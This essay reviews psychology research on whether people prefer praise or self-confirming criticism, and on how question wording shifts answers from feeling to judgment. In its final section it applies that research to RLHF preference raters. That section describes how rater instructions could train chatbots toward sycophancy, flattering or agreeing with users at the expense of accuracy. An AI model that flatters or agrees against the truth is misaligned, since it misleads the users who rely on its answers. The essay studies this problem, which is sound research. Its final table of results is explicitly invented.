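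The question lists have a weakness. A woman who thinks she is hopeless at sport may skip the question about her greatest sporting asset because she doesn't think she has one and expects a meaningless answer. She would be judging which question makes sense, and might not want anyone to confirm her opinion of herself.

A third experiment avoided this problem by having students choose between people instead of questions. Groups of four strangers introduced themselves and rated one another, and the researchers then replaced the ratings with invented ones. Each student learned that one person had praised their best trait, another had praised their worst trait, and a third had criticised their worst trait. The criticism matched the student's own earlier rating exactly. Of the 26 students, 22 preferred the person who praised their best trait to the critic, and 22 preferred that person to the one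 who praised their worst trait. Between the other two, 16 chose the critic and 10 chose the person who praised their worst trait.

The two motives conflict only in that last result, and 16 to 10 is close to an even split (*p* = .069 on the students' ratings of how strongly they preferred each person). Swann and colleagues had also picked students with a clearly negative view of their worst trait. In the computer experiment, when they included women whose worst trait was only middling or even good, the preference for bad news about it disappeared, and the average was one question of each kind. They concluded that only quite negative self-views lead people to seek criticism.

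People can't always steer the conversation towards their strengths, though. Swann and colleagues point out that others form opinions of a person's likability or social skill whether or not she asks, and that friends who think badly of one of her traits tend to think badly of her overall. Someone with many negative self-views may then have to choose between people who think well of her overall and people who don't.

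### The reasons people gave

In *Why People Self-Verify* (1992), Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler had participants think aloud into a tape recorder while choosing between a partner who had evaluated them favourably and one who had evaluated them unfavourably. Those with positive self-views seemed to choose the favourable partner both because the praise was pleasant and because it confirmed their self-views. When people with negative self-views chose the unfavourable partner, the best explanation was that this partner seemed to see them accurately. Ashokkumar and Swann quote one of them as saying that the unfavourable partner "better reflects my own view of myself, from experience".

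Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, summarises research in which people who chose a critic also expected a smoother conversation with them and rarely mentioned wanting to improve themselves. It adds that people picked critics even when they could have joined a different experiment. This suggests that the critic attracted them and they weren't only avoiding a flatterer whom they might disappoint.

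According to Ashokkumar and Swann, people with negative self-views were drawn to the favourable evaluation at first but then became wary of it. So at least some of them liked the praise and decided against it anyway. We can't tell from their remarks whether they wanted their self-views confirmed, because someone who had merely inferred that the critic was the better judge of character would say the same things. People also can't always report why they chose something, and few would admit on tape that they wanted someone to think badly of them.

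It is also unclear how many people with negative self-views chose the critic. Ashokkumar and Swann write that people with negative self-views tended to, but the meta-analysis lists the study with a valence effect of .14 and a match effect of .13, which would mean that they split about evenly. The row above, for a different study, has the same two figures, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

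### When the critic might reject you

In all these experiments the critic was a stranger or a computer, and disapproval had little consequence for the participant. *To belong or to self-enhance?* (Rudich and Vallacher, 1999) reports four studies that varied the stakes. People chose between partners whose feedback combined acceptance and praise in different ways.

Kwang and Swann give very different figures for the first two studies, which had about 50 people each. In the first, the match effect was .36 and the valence effect .06, much as in Swann's experiments. In the second, participants had reason to think that the critic would also reject them, and the match effect was −.62 and the valence effect .60. By these figures, confident participants hardly cared which partner they got, while those with negative self-views strongly favoured the accepting one.

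The compensatory form of self-enhancement theory predicts this pattern, which is rare in this literature. Craving praise could explain it, but so could fear of rejection, which may be stronger in people who doubt that others will accept them. Rudich, Sedikides and Gregg (2006) found a similar pattern in *Self-esteem moderates preferences for accepting versus rejecting interaction partners*. In one of their experiments, people with high self-esteem chose a high-status evaluator who rejected them over a low-status one who accepted them, while people with low self-esteem did not.

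Kwang and Swann left out this second study because it combined criticism with rejection. That is a fair reason, but with its 50 people included, the averages for choosing an evaluator are .17 for valence and .10 for the match, which reverses the order in the table above.

### Dating and marriage

Kwang and Swann used the same idea to explain studies of couples. They expected people who are dating, who run a greater risk of rejection, to want praise, and married people to want their spouses to know them as they are. They divided the studies by rejection risk and compared how relationship quality varied with the partner's opinion. The last two rows of the table divide the same figures more simply, into dating and married couples.

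| Studies | Entries | Valence effect | Match effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rejection risk | 10 | .31 | .08 |
| Low rejection risk | 5 | .05 | .19 |
| All dating couples | 5 | .36 | .20 |
| All married couples | 10 | .15 | .08 |

In the first two rows the stronger effect changes with the risk of rejection, as Kwang and Swann predicted. In the last two it doesn't, because they put half of the marital entries in the high-risk group. They reasoned that criticism of a spouse's warmth or worth as a person threatens a marriage, while criticism of a spouse's athletic ability doesn't. This is sensible, but other analysts might have sorted the studies differently, and Kwang and Swann chose their rule with Rudich and Vallacher's result already in mind.

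The sorting also separated the studies by what researchers measured. The three studies of marital satisfaction that met the final rules are all in the high-risk group, while the low-risk group contains only studies of intimacy, separation and divorce. Satisfaction is close to a feeling, and feelings favour praise in most of the evidence. Kwang and Swann acknowledge in a footnote that the match effect appeared for intimacy and divorce but not for marital satisfaction. So the difference they attribute to rejection may partly be the familiar one between feelings and other reactions.

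Another problem is that a study of romantic attraction by Katz and Beach contradicts the theory. It found the largest match effect in either group, .88, among people at the very start of a possible relationship, when the risk of rejection should be greatest. Without this study, the average match effect in the high-risk group is −.04.

Two comparisons depend less on the sorting. In 1994, Swann, De La Ronde and Hixon measured intimacy in dating and married couples. Among 179 dating people, the valence effect was .19 and the match effect was zero. Among 165 married people, the valence effect was zero and the match effect was .30. Neff and Karney followed married couples to see who divorced, and compared the spouses' views of each other's specific traits with their views of each other's overall worth. The match effect was about .16 for specific traits and −.03 for overall worth, and the valence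 effect was about .05 for both. The couples and the outcome were the same for both kinds of view, so a difference between samples can't explain this result.

Even so, researchers can't randomly assign people to marry, which makes it hard to tell what causes these patterns. Ashokkumar and Swann suggest that people want praise until they are confident that the partner is "hooked", and then want the partner to know them. But couples who were uncomfortable with each other's honest opinions may have separated before marrying. Closeness could also produce the match between people's self-views and their spouses' views of them, because spouses who talk openly learn how they each see themselves. The effects are also small, since a correlation of .16 corresponds to less than 3% of the variation in who divorces.

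### Does the pattern hold outside America?

Much of this research comes from American universities, and psychologists have long argued over whether people in more collectivist cultures want to think well of themselves in the same way. In *Do people want to be flattered or understood?*, Seih, Buhrmester and colleagues (2013) tested the match effect in India and Taiwan. They measured whether people believed feedback but didn't ask them to choose any, so their results concern the judgment side of the crossfire.

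In the first experiment, 108 Americans and 108 Indians on an online work platform filled in the social-confidence questionnaire that Swann's team used in 1987. They imagined that two acquaintances, two employers and two friends had each written about them, and rated the accuracy of a favourable and an unfavourable note adapted from that study. Both groups tended to believe the note that matched their self-view, and this tendency was stronger among the Americans. Overall, the Indians rated praise as more accurate than criticism, but the Americans did not.

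The second experiment compared 44 American and 42 Taiwanese students from the top and bottom quarters of their classes. They believed that two other participants had really evaluated them, and they rated how well each evaluator understood them. This time the match effect was about the same size in both countries. Both groups also felt better understood by the favourable evaluator (an average of 7.02 against 3.19 on an 11-point scale), and this difference was larger among the Americans.

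The match effect therefore appeared in all four samples, while the valence effect varied at least as much between experiments as between countries. Seih and colleagues suggest that the match effect is universal, but four samples, one of them Indians comfortable answering in English online, can't establish that. The samples are still better evidence than the only earlier comparison the researchers found, which used Asian Americans.

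The results of the two experiments differ most for Americans with negative self-views, who believed the criticism in the first and strongly favoured the praise in the second. Seih and colleagues suspect that the form of the feedback explains the difference. In the first experiment people read a sentence saying that they didn't seem very socially confident, and in the second they saw scores averaging 4.67 from the critic and 8.67 from the admirer. A vague sentence is easier to accept than a low number, because the reader can decide how bad it is. The critic's scores may also have seemed too low even to people with negative self-views, because the students with "negative" self-views in 1987 had placed themselves near the middle of the scale.

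## Can the wording of a question decide whether people answer from feeling or from judgment?

Seih and colleagues suspected that people took criticism differently when it came as a sentence than as a low score. The form of the question may matter too. Researchers in the crossfire studies measured mood and accuracy on separate scales and did not ask which of two evaluations was better. Someone answering that question could go by how each evaluation made her feel, how true each seemed, or both.

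Closer evidence comes from experiments with moods, consumer choices and posters, in which psychologists asked people about much the same thing under different conditions. This evidence is still indirect, because the participants weren't choosing between a "better" and a "more accurate" description of themselves.

### Feelings as the answer to an overall question

People often consult their feelings when they evaluate something as a whole. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore tested this in 1983, in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, and the idea grew into feelings-as-information theory. As Schwarz (2010) explains in *Feelings-as-Information Theory*, people tend to assume that a feeling is about whatever they are attending to, but they stop relying on it if they trace it to something else.

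In the first experiment, 61 undergraduates sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room and described a happy or a sad event from their lives in detail. Schwarz and Clore (2003), in *Mood as Information*, recall that the odd room suited their cover story. The researchers told some students that the room had made earlier participants depressed and tense, others that it had made them elated, and the rest nothing. The students then rated their satisfaction with life on a scale that went up to 11.

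| What students had heard about the room | After describing a happy event | After describing a sad event | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes people tense | 9.6 | 8.6 | 1.0 |
| Nothing | 8.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| It makes people elated | 9.7 | 4.4 | 5.3 |

A comparison group whose mood the researchers had not tried to change averaged 8.9. Sad students who could blame the room rated their lives about as highly as that group did, while those who felt sad in a supposedly cheering room gave the lowest ratings of all. Every student answered the same question, so the differences came from how they explained the feeling rather than from the wording. Each of the seven groups had only about nine students, so the individual averages are imprecise.

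In the second, more famous experiment, interviewers who pretended to be calling from out of town phoned 84 students on sunny or rainy days. The students reported more satisfaction with their lives on sunny days. This difference disappeared when the interviewer first asked in passing about the weather, so an earlier question changed the answer to a later one.

The weather result has not held up. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) reports that weather made essentially no difference in about 90,000 answers to an Australian survey, and cites a study of a million Americans that also found no effect, even on unseasonably sunny or cloudy days. The 1983 gap was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, which is hard to believe because other research finds a gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse.

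Simonsohn adds that these failures don't refute the theory, since the weather may barely affect mood. Schwarz had objected to him that the 1983 study was about misattributing a mood and that the large surveys hadn't measured mood.

*The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* reports a laboratory study that avoids that objection. The researchers successfully put people in good and bad moods, then asked about their working conditions, health and personality. The answers changed little or not at all. There were hints of an effect on a few questions, including job satisfaction and support from co-workers, but with so many tests some of these could be due to chance. The researchers caution that their conclusion may apply only to neutrally phrased questions.

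A passing mood therefore doesn't reliably influence what people say. The pleasure of a compliment is different, because it comes from the thing being evaluated. Schwarz calls such feelings "integral" and argues that they give people valid information about their own response. If someone asks the awkward woman whether the observer's note was good, she isn't wrong to count the pleasure it gave her. But it is hard to show that she does count it, because a kind note differs from an unkind one in content as well as in how it feels. Schwarz raises this problem with other researchers' work on integral feelings.

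### One feeling, two questions

Feelings-as-information theory also holds that people draw different conclusions from the same feeling depending on what they are asked. Schwarz describes a 1993 experiment in which Martin, Ward, Achée and Wyer had happy and sad participants list birds. Some had to consider whether they were satisfied with what they had accomplished. The happy ones decided they were and stopped, while the sad ones carried on. Others had to consider whether they were enjoying the task, and this time the happy ones carried on and the sad ones stopped.

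This is good evidence that a word can change an answer, but both questions invited people to consult their feelings. Replacing "satisfied" with "enjoy" changed what a good mood implied about the task, but participants relied on their mood either way. Schwarz and Clore make a similar point about people who feel happy while reading a sad story. Their happiness suggests that the story was pleasant, but it counts against the story when they judge whether it succeeded in being sad.

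To predict a difference between "better" and "accurate", we need evidence that some questions lead people to set their feelings aside. The closest evidence is Michel Pham's 1998 finding, as reported by Schwarz, that mood had more influence when people evaluated how much they would enjoy an activity than when they evaluated its value for academic achievement. Judging usefulness isn't the same as judging truth, but in both cases people can see that their own enjoyment is irrelevant. The finding also suggests that the purpose of the evaluation matters more than the particular word. "Which is better?" leaves the purpose open, so someone who wants cheering up might answer it differently than if she were preparing for a job interview.

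A feeling can even push an answer in the opposite direction. In a 1987 experiment, Schwarz and colleagues put students in a very pleasant or a very unpleasant room. Those in the pleasant room were more satisfied with their lives but less satisfied with their housing, presumably because their own rooms looked shabby by comparison. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of such effects, reports that people rated funny film clips more highly after an unpleasant film than after a pleasant one. Similarly, mild praise from one observer might feel like criticism after lavish praise from another, and a question that puts the two side by side makes that comparison more likely.

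Time and knowledge also affect how much people rely on feeling, even when the question stays the same. Schwarz reports that moods influence judgments more when people are short of time or attention, and less when they know a lot about the subject. The 1990 feedback studies fit this, since hurried participants chose the favourable evaluator whatever they thought of themselves. A hurried person might well answer "which is more accurate?" partly from feeling, and someone who knows the subject might answer "which is better?" mostly from that knowledge.

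The order of questions can matter because how people explain a feeling when answering the first question can affect their answer to the second. Schwarz and Xu had people recall either two or ten details of the Oklahoma City bombing. Recalling ten was harder. People asked first for the date took the difficulty as a sign that the bombing had happened long ago, and later said it had been very important to them, since they could still remember so much. People asked first how important it had been took the difficulty as a sign that it hadn't mattered much to them, and then dated it as more recent. This carry-over doesn't always happen. In the 1987 speech experiment, the order of questions changed reported mood but not judgments.

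### "I think" and "I feel"

Zakary Tormala and his co-author Mayer studied the phrases "I think" and "I feel" in persuasive messages rather than in questions. They proposed that a message persuades better when its wording matches its audience or its topic, so "I think" works better on people who approach things through thought, and "I feel" on people who approach them through emotion. In one study, according to Stanford GSB (2010), women were more persuaded by a film advertisement when it quoted reviews that began "I feel", and men when the reviews began "I think".

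Each participant read only one version, so the researchers compared groups. Apart from one word, the two advertisements were basically the same, which makes this a fairly clean test of that word. But every participant answered the same question afterwards, so the study can't show whether "which do you feel is better?" and "which do you think is better?" would get different answers from the same person.

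The "I feel" wording did not persuade everybody more. If the results carry over to questions at all, they suggest that a word's effect would depend on who is answering, and a person's usual approach might matter as much as the wording. People also often say "I feel that the second one is wrong" to report a belief, which further weakens the contrast between "feel" and "think".

### Choosing, matching and rating

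The format in which people express a preference also affects which qualities they give weight to. In 1988 Tversky, Sattath and Slovic compared choosing with *matching*, in which a person fills in a missing value so that two options become equally attractive.

Suppose a shopper compares headphones that score 9 for quality and cost $100 with headphones that score 6 and cost $60. In a matching task, the researcher hides the $100 price and asks what the better pair would have to cost to be exactly as attractive as the cheaper pair. If she says $80, she should prefer the cheaper pair, because the better one costs $20 more than that. But when she has to choose between them, she may take the better pair because quality matters more to her than price. In what psychologists call the *prominence effect*, people favour the option that is best on the most important attribute more often when they choose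 than when they match.

*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports the same pattern across more formats. People favoured the option that was best on the most important attribute more when they chose between options or judged how strongly they preferred one than when they matched options or put a money value on each. Rating scales fell in between. The researchers' explanation is that people can settle a choice with a qualitative argument such as "quality comes first", while filling in a number forces them to work out how much of one thing they would give up for another.

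If the awkward woman thinks accuracy matters most in an evaluation, making her choose between the two evaluations should push her towards the critic, even if nobody mentions accuracy. Rating them separately should let pleasure influence her more. In the pooled feedback studies, people's choices depended less on praise than their ratings did, though differences between research teams could explain that. Asking her how much better one evaluation is would work much like asking her to choose, because judgments of strength behaved like choices.

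The prominence effect can strengthen a priority that a person already has, so the same format would push someone who wants above all to feel encouraged towards the flatterer. The effect also applies to ordinary trade-offs, such as price against quality, which people can make without much emotion. The format therefore doesn't decide whether people answer from feeling or from judgment.

### Giving reasons first

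A plain choice may leave room for feeling, and asking people for their reasons is one way to try to get a more considered answer. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues tested what happens when people give reasons before they choose. They showed 43 female students five posters: two paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous pictures, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, knowing they wouldn't have to hand in what they wrote. The others answered questions in writing about their studies and career plans.

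All the students rated the posters, and each then chose one to take home while the experimenter was out of the room. Of the 21 who hadn't analysed their tastes, 20 (95%) took an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 who had (64%). The question and format were the same for everyone.

Wilson and colleagues think that students wrote down the reasons that were easiest to put into words, then adopted the opinion those reasons implied. It was apparently easier to say what is appealing about a funny cat than about a Monet. On average, the students gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, while their reasons for and against the art posters were more evenly balanced. The opinions implied by their reasons correlated .93 with the ratings they gave afterwards.

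An average of 25 days later, another experimenter reached 40 of the students by phone. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters, as measured by whether they had kept and hung them, how much they liked them and what price they would accept for them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the reasons faded and the students went back to their usual tastes. This can't be the whole explanation, because students who gave reasons and still took an art poster were also less satisfied than those who took one without giving reasons (averaging −.10 against .23 on a standardised scale). These groups are small, though, and the students' own choices determined who was in each.

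The effect seemed to depend on knowledge of art. Among students who had taken few art courses, giving reasons lowered the average rating of the art posters from 7.39 to 5.56 on a nine-point scale. Among those who had taken more, the averages were 6.25 without reasons and 6.50 with them. The evidence for this difference between the groups is weak (*p* = .10), but Wilson had found something similar with political attitudes.

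In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste strawberry jams. Those who analysed their reasons for liking or disliking the jams agreed less with expert ratings than those who didn't. Similarly, students who analysed why they wanted to take particular courses made choices that matched other students' evaluations of the courses less closely.

These studies are about taste, so they don't show that giving reasons makes people worse at judging facts. A person who has to explain why a description of her is accurate must look for evidence, and the evidence may be good. But the studies do show that asking people for reasons can change the answers they give. In the 1992 feedback study, participants thought aloud while they chose a partner. "He described me correctly" is easier to say to a tape recorder than "I want to be near someone who likes me", so talking may have nudged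 some of them towards the critic. Wilson and colleagues note that focusing on a feeling without trying to explain it doesn't disrupt people's attitudes in the same way.

### When "accurate" means "I liked it"

A *halo effect* occurs when a general impression of something affects ratings of its particular qualities. A reader who enjoys an evaluation may call it accurate, perceptive and well written without considering those qualities separately. If that happens often, asking about accuracy won't keep feeling out of the answer.

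Stake's experiment and the pooled accuracy ratings give some reason to expect this, because praise raised the ratings in both, but neither proves that liking was the cause.

Even when asked whether a factual statement is true, people don't always judge by evidence alone. Schwarz describes a study in which people were more likely to call statements such as "Osorno is a city in Chile" true when the colours made them easy to read. His explanation is that easily read statements seem familiar, and people take familiarity as a sign of truth. He also notes that easy reading is mildly pleasant, so pleasure might contribute. Praise wouldn't necessarily have the same effect.

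Mood may also affect the size of the halo. Schwarz cites a 1988 study by Sinclair in which sad people showed smaller halo effects when forming impressions of others, and an experiment in which sad participants considered the arguments in a message more carefully than happy ones did. If the same is true of feedback, people could judge the accuracy of praise less carefully than that of criticism. Accuracy ratings would then be more closely tied to liking after praise than after criticism. The 1987 averages can't show whether this happened.

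"Better" is ambiguous in the other direction, because being true is part of what makes an evaluation good, particularly for someone who wants to use it. Some people in the 1992 study chose the critic for the sake of accuracy, although the researchers had asked them only to pick a partner.

Suppose both questions draw on feeling and judgment, but in different proportions. The awkward woman rates the observer's compliment 8 out of 10 for pleasantness and 3 for truth, and the criticism 3 for pleasantness and 7 for truth. If she gives pleasantness a weight of *w* and truth a weight of 1 − *w*, the compliment scores 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) and the criticism scores 3*w* + 7(1 − *w*). She therefore prefers the compliment only when *w* is above 4/9, or about 44%.

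If "which is better?" leads her to put 40% of the weight on pleasantness and "which is more accurate?" only 20%, she picks the criticism both times, even though the second question halves the weight she gives to her feelings. If the weights are 60% and 50%, she picks the compliment both times. Her choice changes only when one weight is above 44% and the other is below it. In the first case, scoring the criticism and the compliment separately would show the effect of the wording, because the criticism's lead would grow from 0.4 points to 2.2.

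## What does the split predict for people who compare AI answers?

A *preference rater* is a person who compares or scores AI answers to produce training data. A rater comparing two chatbot answers weighs them much as the awkward woman weighs the compliment against the criticism, except that the rater's choice also helps train the chatbot. If the wording of a question affects whether raters answer from feeling or from judgment, it could also affect how chatbots treat their users.

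### From a choice to a chatbot

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model of this kind. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each request. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, so four answers gave six comparisons and nine gave 36. They used these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which scores answers to predict which one a rater would prefer. They then trained the language model to write answers that score highly.

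If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *a* and *b*, it predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*)). Equal scores mean an even chance. If 70% of raters choose a flattering answer over a critical one, the model should learn to score the flattering one about 0.85 higher. The model can't learn their reasons from these choices, because a rater who enjoyed the flattery and a rater who believed it submit the same choice.

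Training can then exaggerate the raters' preference. The flattering answer always scores higher, so training favours giving it every time, even though 30% of raters chose the other one. OpenAI limited this effect with a penalty that grew as the model's answers drifted from what it would have written before this training.

### What developers ask raters

In its early instructions, OpenAI told contractors producing training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as "what we really care about". In borderline cases, evaluators had to ask themselves "which output would you rather receive" from a customer assistant, and they could easily answer by choosing the one they liked more.

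Anthropic used a similar process, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model and at each turn chose the "more helpful and honest response" of two. Anthropic told them that "lying isn't helpful" but largely let them decide what helpful meant. The researchers didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. In an experiment on common misconceptions, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) gave crowdworkers even less instruction. The workers saw the prompt and the answers, chose the better answer, and were told not to check facts elsewhere.

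More recent instructions often still ask raters for an overall verdict. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large set of comparisons collected by the chip company NVIDIA. Raters said whether one answer was "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. NVIDIA encouraged them to check claims on the internet and forbade them to use AI tools. Under the guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), raters pick the research report that, "taken as a whole", better meets the need behind the request. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose the answer "they would prefer to receive".

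Other projects separate the criteria. Raters for *PRIMEAPE* (2026) answer both "Which response is more truthful?" and "Which response is best?", where the best response is the one most helpful and satisfactory for the user. The instructions in *PADMÉ* (2026) begin "Judge one criterion, and nothing else", and warn that a conversation can fail its task and still win on the criterion. Both projects collected these judgments to check automated evaluators.

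In these examples, developers who collect training data mostly ask raters which answer is better, more helpful or preferable, and sometimes include honesty in the question. People who ask only about truthfulness are mostly running evaluations. The examples come from a handful of published guidelines, and the largest developers may now give their raters different instructions.

### The hypothesis

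The crossfire research suggests the hypothesis that raters respond mainly from feeling when asked which answer is better, and choose the more pleasant one. When asked which is more accurate, they would respond mainly from judgment and choose the one that fits what they already believe.

Suppose the awkward woman asks a chatbot whether she would be good at running events for clients, and gets two answers to compare. The first says she would put everyone at ease, and the second says she would probably find so many strangers hard work. According to the hypothesis, she will call the first answer better and the second more accurate. Her confident sister will choose the first answer both times, because she enjoys it and believes it. A developer who asked only people like the sister which answer was better and which was more accurate would conclude that the wording of the question made no difference.

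The prediction is less clear when raters are asked which answer is more "helpful", because the word may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*). A rater who takes it to mean informative should choose much as if asked about accuracy, while one who takes it to mean supportive should favour the complimentary answer. Developers can't detect this difference by asking the same rater twice, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "supportive" will answer consistently even if the developer meant something else.

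### Accurate by whose lights?

In the 1987 experiment, students' accuracy ratings depended on whether the note matched their self-views, and nobody told them whether the note was true. If raters behave the same way, developers who ask them which answer is more accurate will end up favouring answers that agree with the raters.

Suppose 100 raters each ask an AI whether they are good at public speaking, then compare an answer that says they are with one that says they aren't. Seventy of the raters think they are good, but only 50 of the 100 are. If all of them pick the answer they already agree with as the accurate one, 70 will pick the praise, and at least 20 of those will be wrong. So at most 80 of the 100 will pick the true answer. If their opinions of themselves are inaccurate enough, they could do worse than chance.

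*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. If the hypothesis is right, asking raters which answer is better encourages flattery, while asking which is more accurate encourages agreement. When someone overrates her own work, flattering her also means agreeing with her. She will enjoy hearing that her novel is ready for publishers and will also believe it, so both questions encourage sycophancy.

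The same reasoning applies to beliefs about other subjects. A rater who thinks that people use only a tenth of their brains may call an answer that repeats the myth accurate, even if she has no wish for confirmation. Ordinary inference from her mistaken belief is enough, as the earlier example with competent and guessing evaluators showed. When raters' beliefs are mostly right, raters who prefer answers they agree with will also tend to prefer true ones.

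### Praise would still usually win

A second reason to doubt that asking about accuracy would remove flattery is that most people think fairly well of themselves, so they should find praise accurate.

The 1987 averages allow a rough calculation. Students with positive self-views rated the favourable note 21.95 points more accurate than the unfavourable one, and the other students rated it 8.60 points less accurate. If 70% of raters have positive self-views, which is Kwang and Swann's rough figure for people in general, praise would be rated more accurate by an average of 0.7 × 21.95 − 0.3 × 8.60, or about 12.8 points. The table repeats the calculation for other mixtures of raters.

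| Share of raters with positive self-views | Average lead of praise in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 22.0 |
| 70% | 12.8 |
| 50% | 6.7 |
| 28% | about 0 |
| 10% | −5.5 |

Raters would favor criticism overall only if fewer than about 28% of them had positive self-views, because confident students rejected criticism much more firmly than less confident students rejected praise.

The researchers recruited only from the two ends of the scale, so applying these averages to a 70–30 split leaves out the people in between and exaggerates the differences. A typical student probably scored about 58 or 59, midway between the cut-offs for the two groups. If the preference for praise rises in a straight line between the groups, which the experiment can't confirm, that student would rate praise about 7 points more accurate than criticism. The preference would disappear at a score of about 53,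 just above the cut-off for the bottom fifth. So if scores followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of the students would find criticism more accurate.

Kwang and Swann's pooled results favour criticism even less than the 1987 experiment does. If a fraction *p* of raters have positive self-views, the earlier formula for a mixed sample becomes *V* + (2*p* − 1)*M*. For accuracy, their pooled valence effect *V* is .31 and their match effect *M* is .33, so raters would prefer criticism on average only if fewer than about 3% of them had positive self-views. The 1987 experiment is therefore close to the best case for the idea that asking about accuracy would favour criticism.

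Criticism does better when raters compare answers than when they score them, because a confident rater's strong preference for praise still counts as only one choice. If all raters chose the answer they found more accurate, and those with positive self-views all chose praise while the rest chose criticism, praise would win 70% of the comparisons. Criticism would win a majority if fewer than half of the raters had positive self-views, whereas with scores that share would have to be below 28% for criticism to come out ahead.

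Data cleaning can further reduce the minority's influence. Wang and colleagues had three to five raters judge each pair, kept the three judgments that agreed most, and dropped pairs on which those three still disagreed widely. Suppose five raters judge each pair, each has a 70% chance of preferring praise, and their disagreements are clear-cut. About 84% of the pairs used in training would then favor praise.

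Anthropic's early datasets left out comparisons in which the rater expressed only the weakest preference, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the "much better" judgments for its tests. Raters in the crossfire, who enjoy one answer but believe the other, might well express weak preferences. If so, these rules would tend to remove their judgments and keep those of confident people who both like and believe the praise. This is a guess, since raters in the crossfire could also settle firmly on one answer.

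### What may not carry over

The students in 1987 read notes about themselves, but many raters judge answers to other people's questions. NVIDIA took its prompts from collections of other people's chats, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors were not the users who wrote the prompts. A compliment on a stranger's poem neither confirms nor contradicts the rater's view of herself. She may have beliefs about poetry, and OpenAI's question about which output she would rather receive encourages her to imagine being the stranger. But imagined pleasure is probably weaker than real pleasure. Anthropic's early crowdworkers, who wrote their own messages, were closer to the students' position. Chatbot users are closer still. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people gave lower ratings for respect and satisfaction to the assistant that best resisted pressure to change correct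 answers.

Users rarely ask a chatbot to judge them. OpenAI's contractors marked 3.9% of one set of test prompts as requests for advice and 0.8% as requests for moral judgment. In the comparison data, 45.6% of prompts were requests for a piece of writing. If the crossfire arises only when an answer is about the user or her work, it may affect a small share of comparisons. Those comparisons could still matter, because a chatbot may learn from them how to treat people who ask what it thinks of them.

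Many answers also concern facts that raters can check, for example by looking up a date or running a piece of code, so that they don't have to rely on their prior beliefs. A student couldn't look up whether she seemed at ease with strangers. NVIDIA's raters could use the internet, and those who judged science or programming answers needed a relevant degree or work experience, which should also make their beliefs more reliable. So the prediction that raters will judge answers they agree with as more accurate is strongest for opinions, personal assessments, and facts that raters don't check because they lack time or are told not to.

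Comparing answers also means making a choice rather than reporting a mood. When people in the feedback studies chose which evaluation to see, they cared more about whether it fit their self-view than whether it praised them, although nobody had mentioned accuracy. Raters may therefore use their judgment even when asked which answer is better, and asking which is more accurate would then get much the same results. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research in which people choose one option over another but give the second a higher score, so results from rating scales, such as those from 1987, may not predict choices at all.

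The 1987 experiment offers a little evidence against a sharp contrast between "better" and "accurate". One of the five questions in its accuracy scale asked how well thought out the note was, which is close to asking whether it was a good note. Yet the students' answers to the five questions were very consistent with one another (.93 on a measure whose maximum is 1), so people who thought the note inaccurate evidently also thought it badly done. A rater judging the quality of an AI answer may link the two in the same way, and then "better" would partly mean "accurate" to her.

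Working conditions could make raters rely more or less on liking. NVIDIA's raters wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice, and those for *PRIMEAPE* wrote two or three sentences on each criterion. Having to give reasons probably makes raters less likely to choose on liking alone, although the poster experiment suggests that it can also make people choose whatever is easiest to defend. Haste should make raters more likely to choose on liking, as it did in the 1990 feedback experiments. About 80% of Anthropic's early data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where, according to the researchers, workers produced data much faster than on a rival platform that made it easy to pay by the hour.

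### An experiment that would test it

A direct test must vary the rater's self-view, whether the answer praises or criticises her, and the wording of the question. None of the crossfire experiments varied all three.

Researchers could first ask people how good they think they are at one skill, such as writing, at least a week before the main session so that the two sets of answers couldn't influence each other. Each participant would then submit a short essay and read two chatbot answers about it. One would neutrally describe what the essay says. The other would be randomly assigned to praise or criticise the writing, at the same length and level of detail. Half the participants would say which answer is better, and half would say which is more accurate. Combining the two kinds of self-view, praise or criticism, and the two questions would give eight groups.

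The results in the table are invented. Each of the first four columns of figures gives the percentage of people who chose the praising or critical answer over the neutral one.

| Invented result | Positive self-view, praise | Positive self-view, criticism | Negative self-view, praise | Negative self-view, criticism | Valence effect | Match effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis true, "better" | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
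| Hypothesis true, "accurate" | 70 | 20 | 35 | 55 | 15 | 35 |
| Wording irrelevant, either question | 70 | 25 | 60 | 35 | 35 | 10 |

The difference between the match effects for the two questions should be 35 points if the hypothesis is true in this strong form and zero if the wording is irrelevant. For an 80% chance of detecting a 35-point difference, researchers would need about 250 participants, spread evenly over the eight groups. For a 15-point difference they would need about 1,400, far more than the older experiments had. They would also have to seek out people with negative self-views, since an unselected sample would contain too few.

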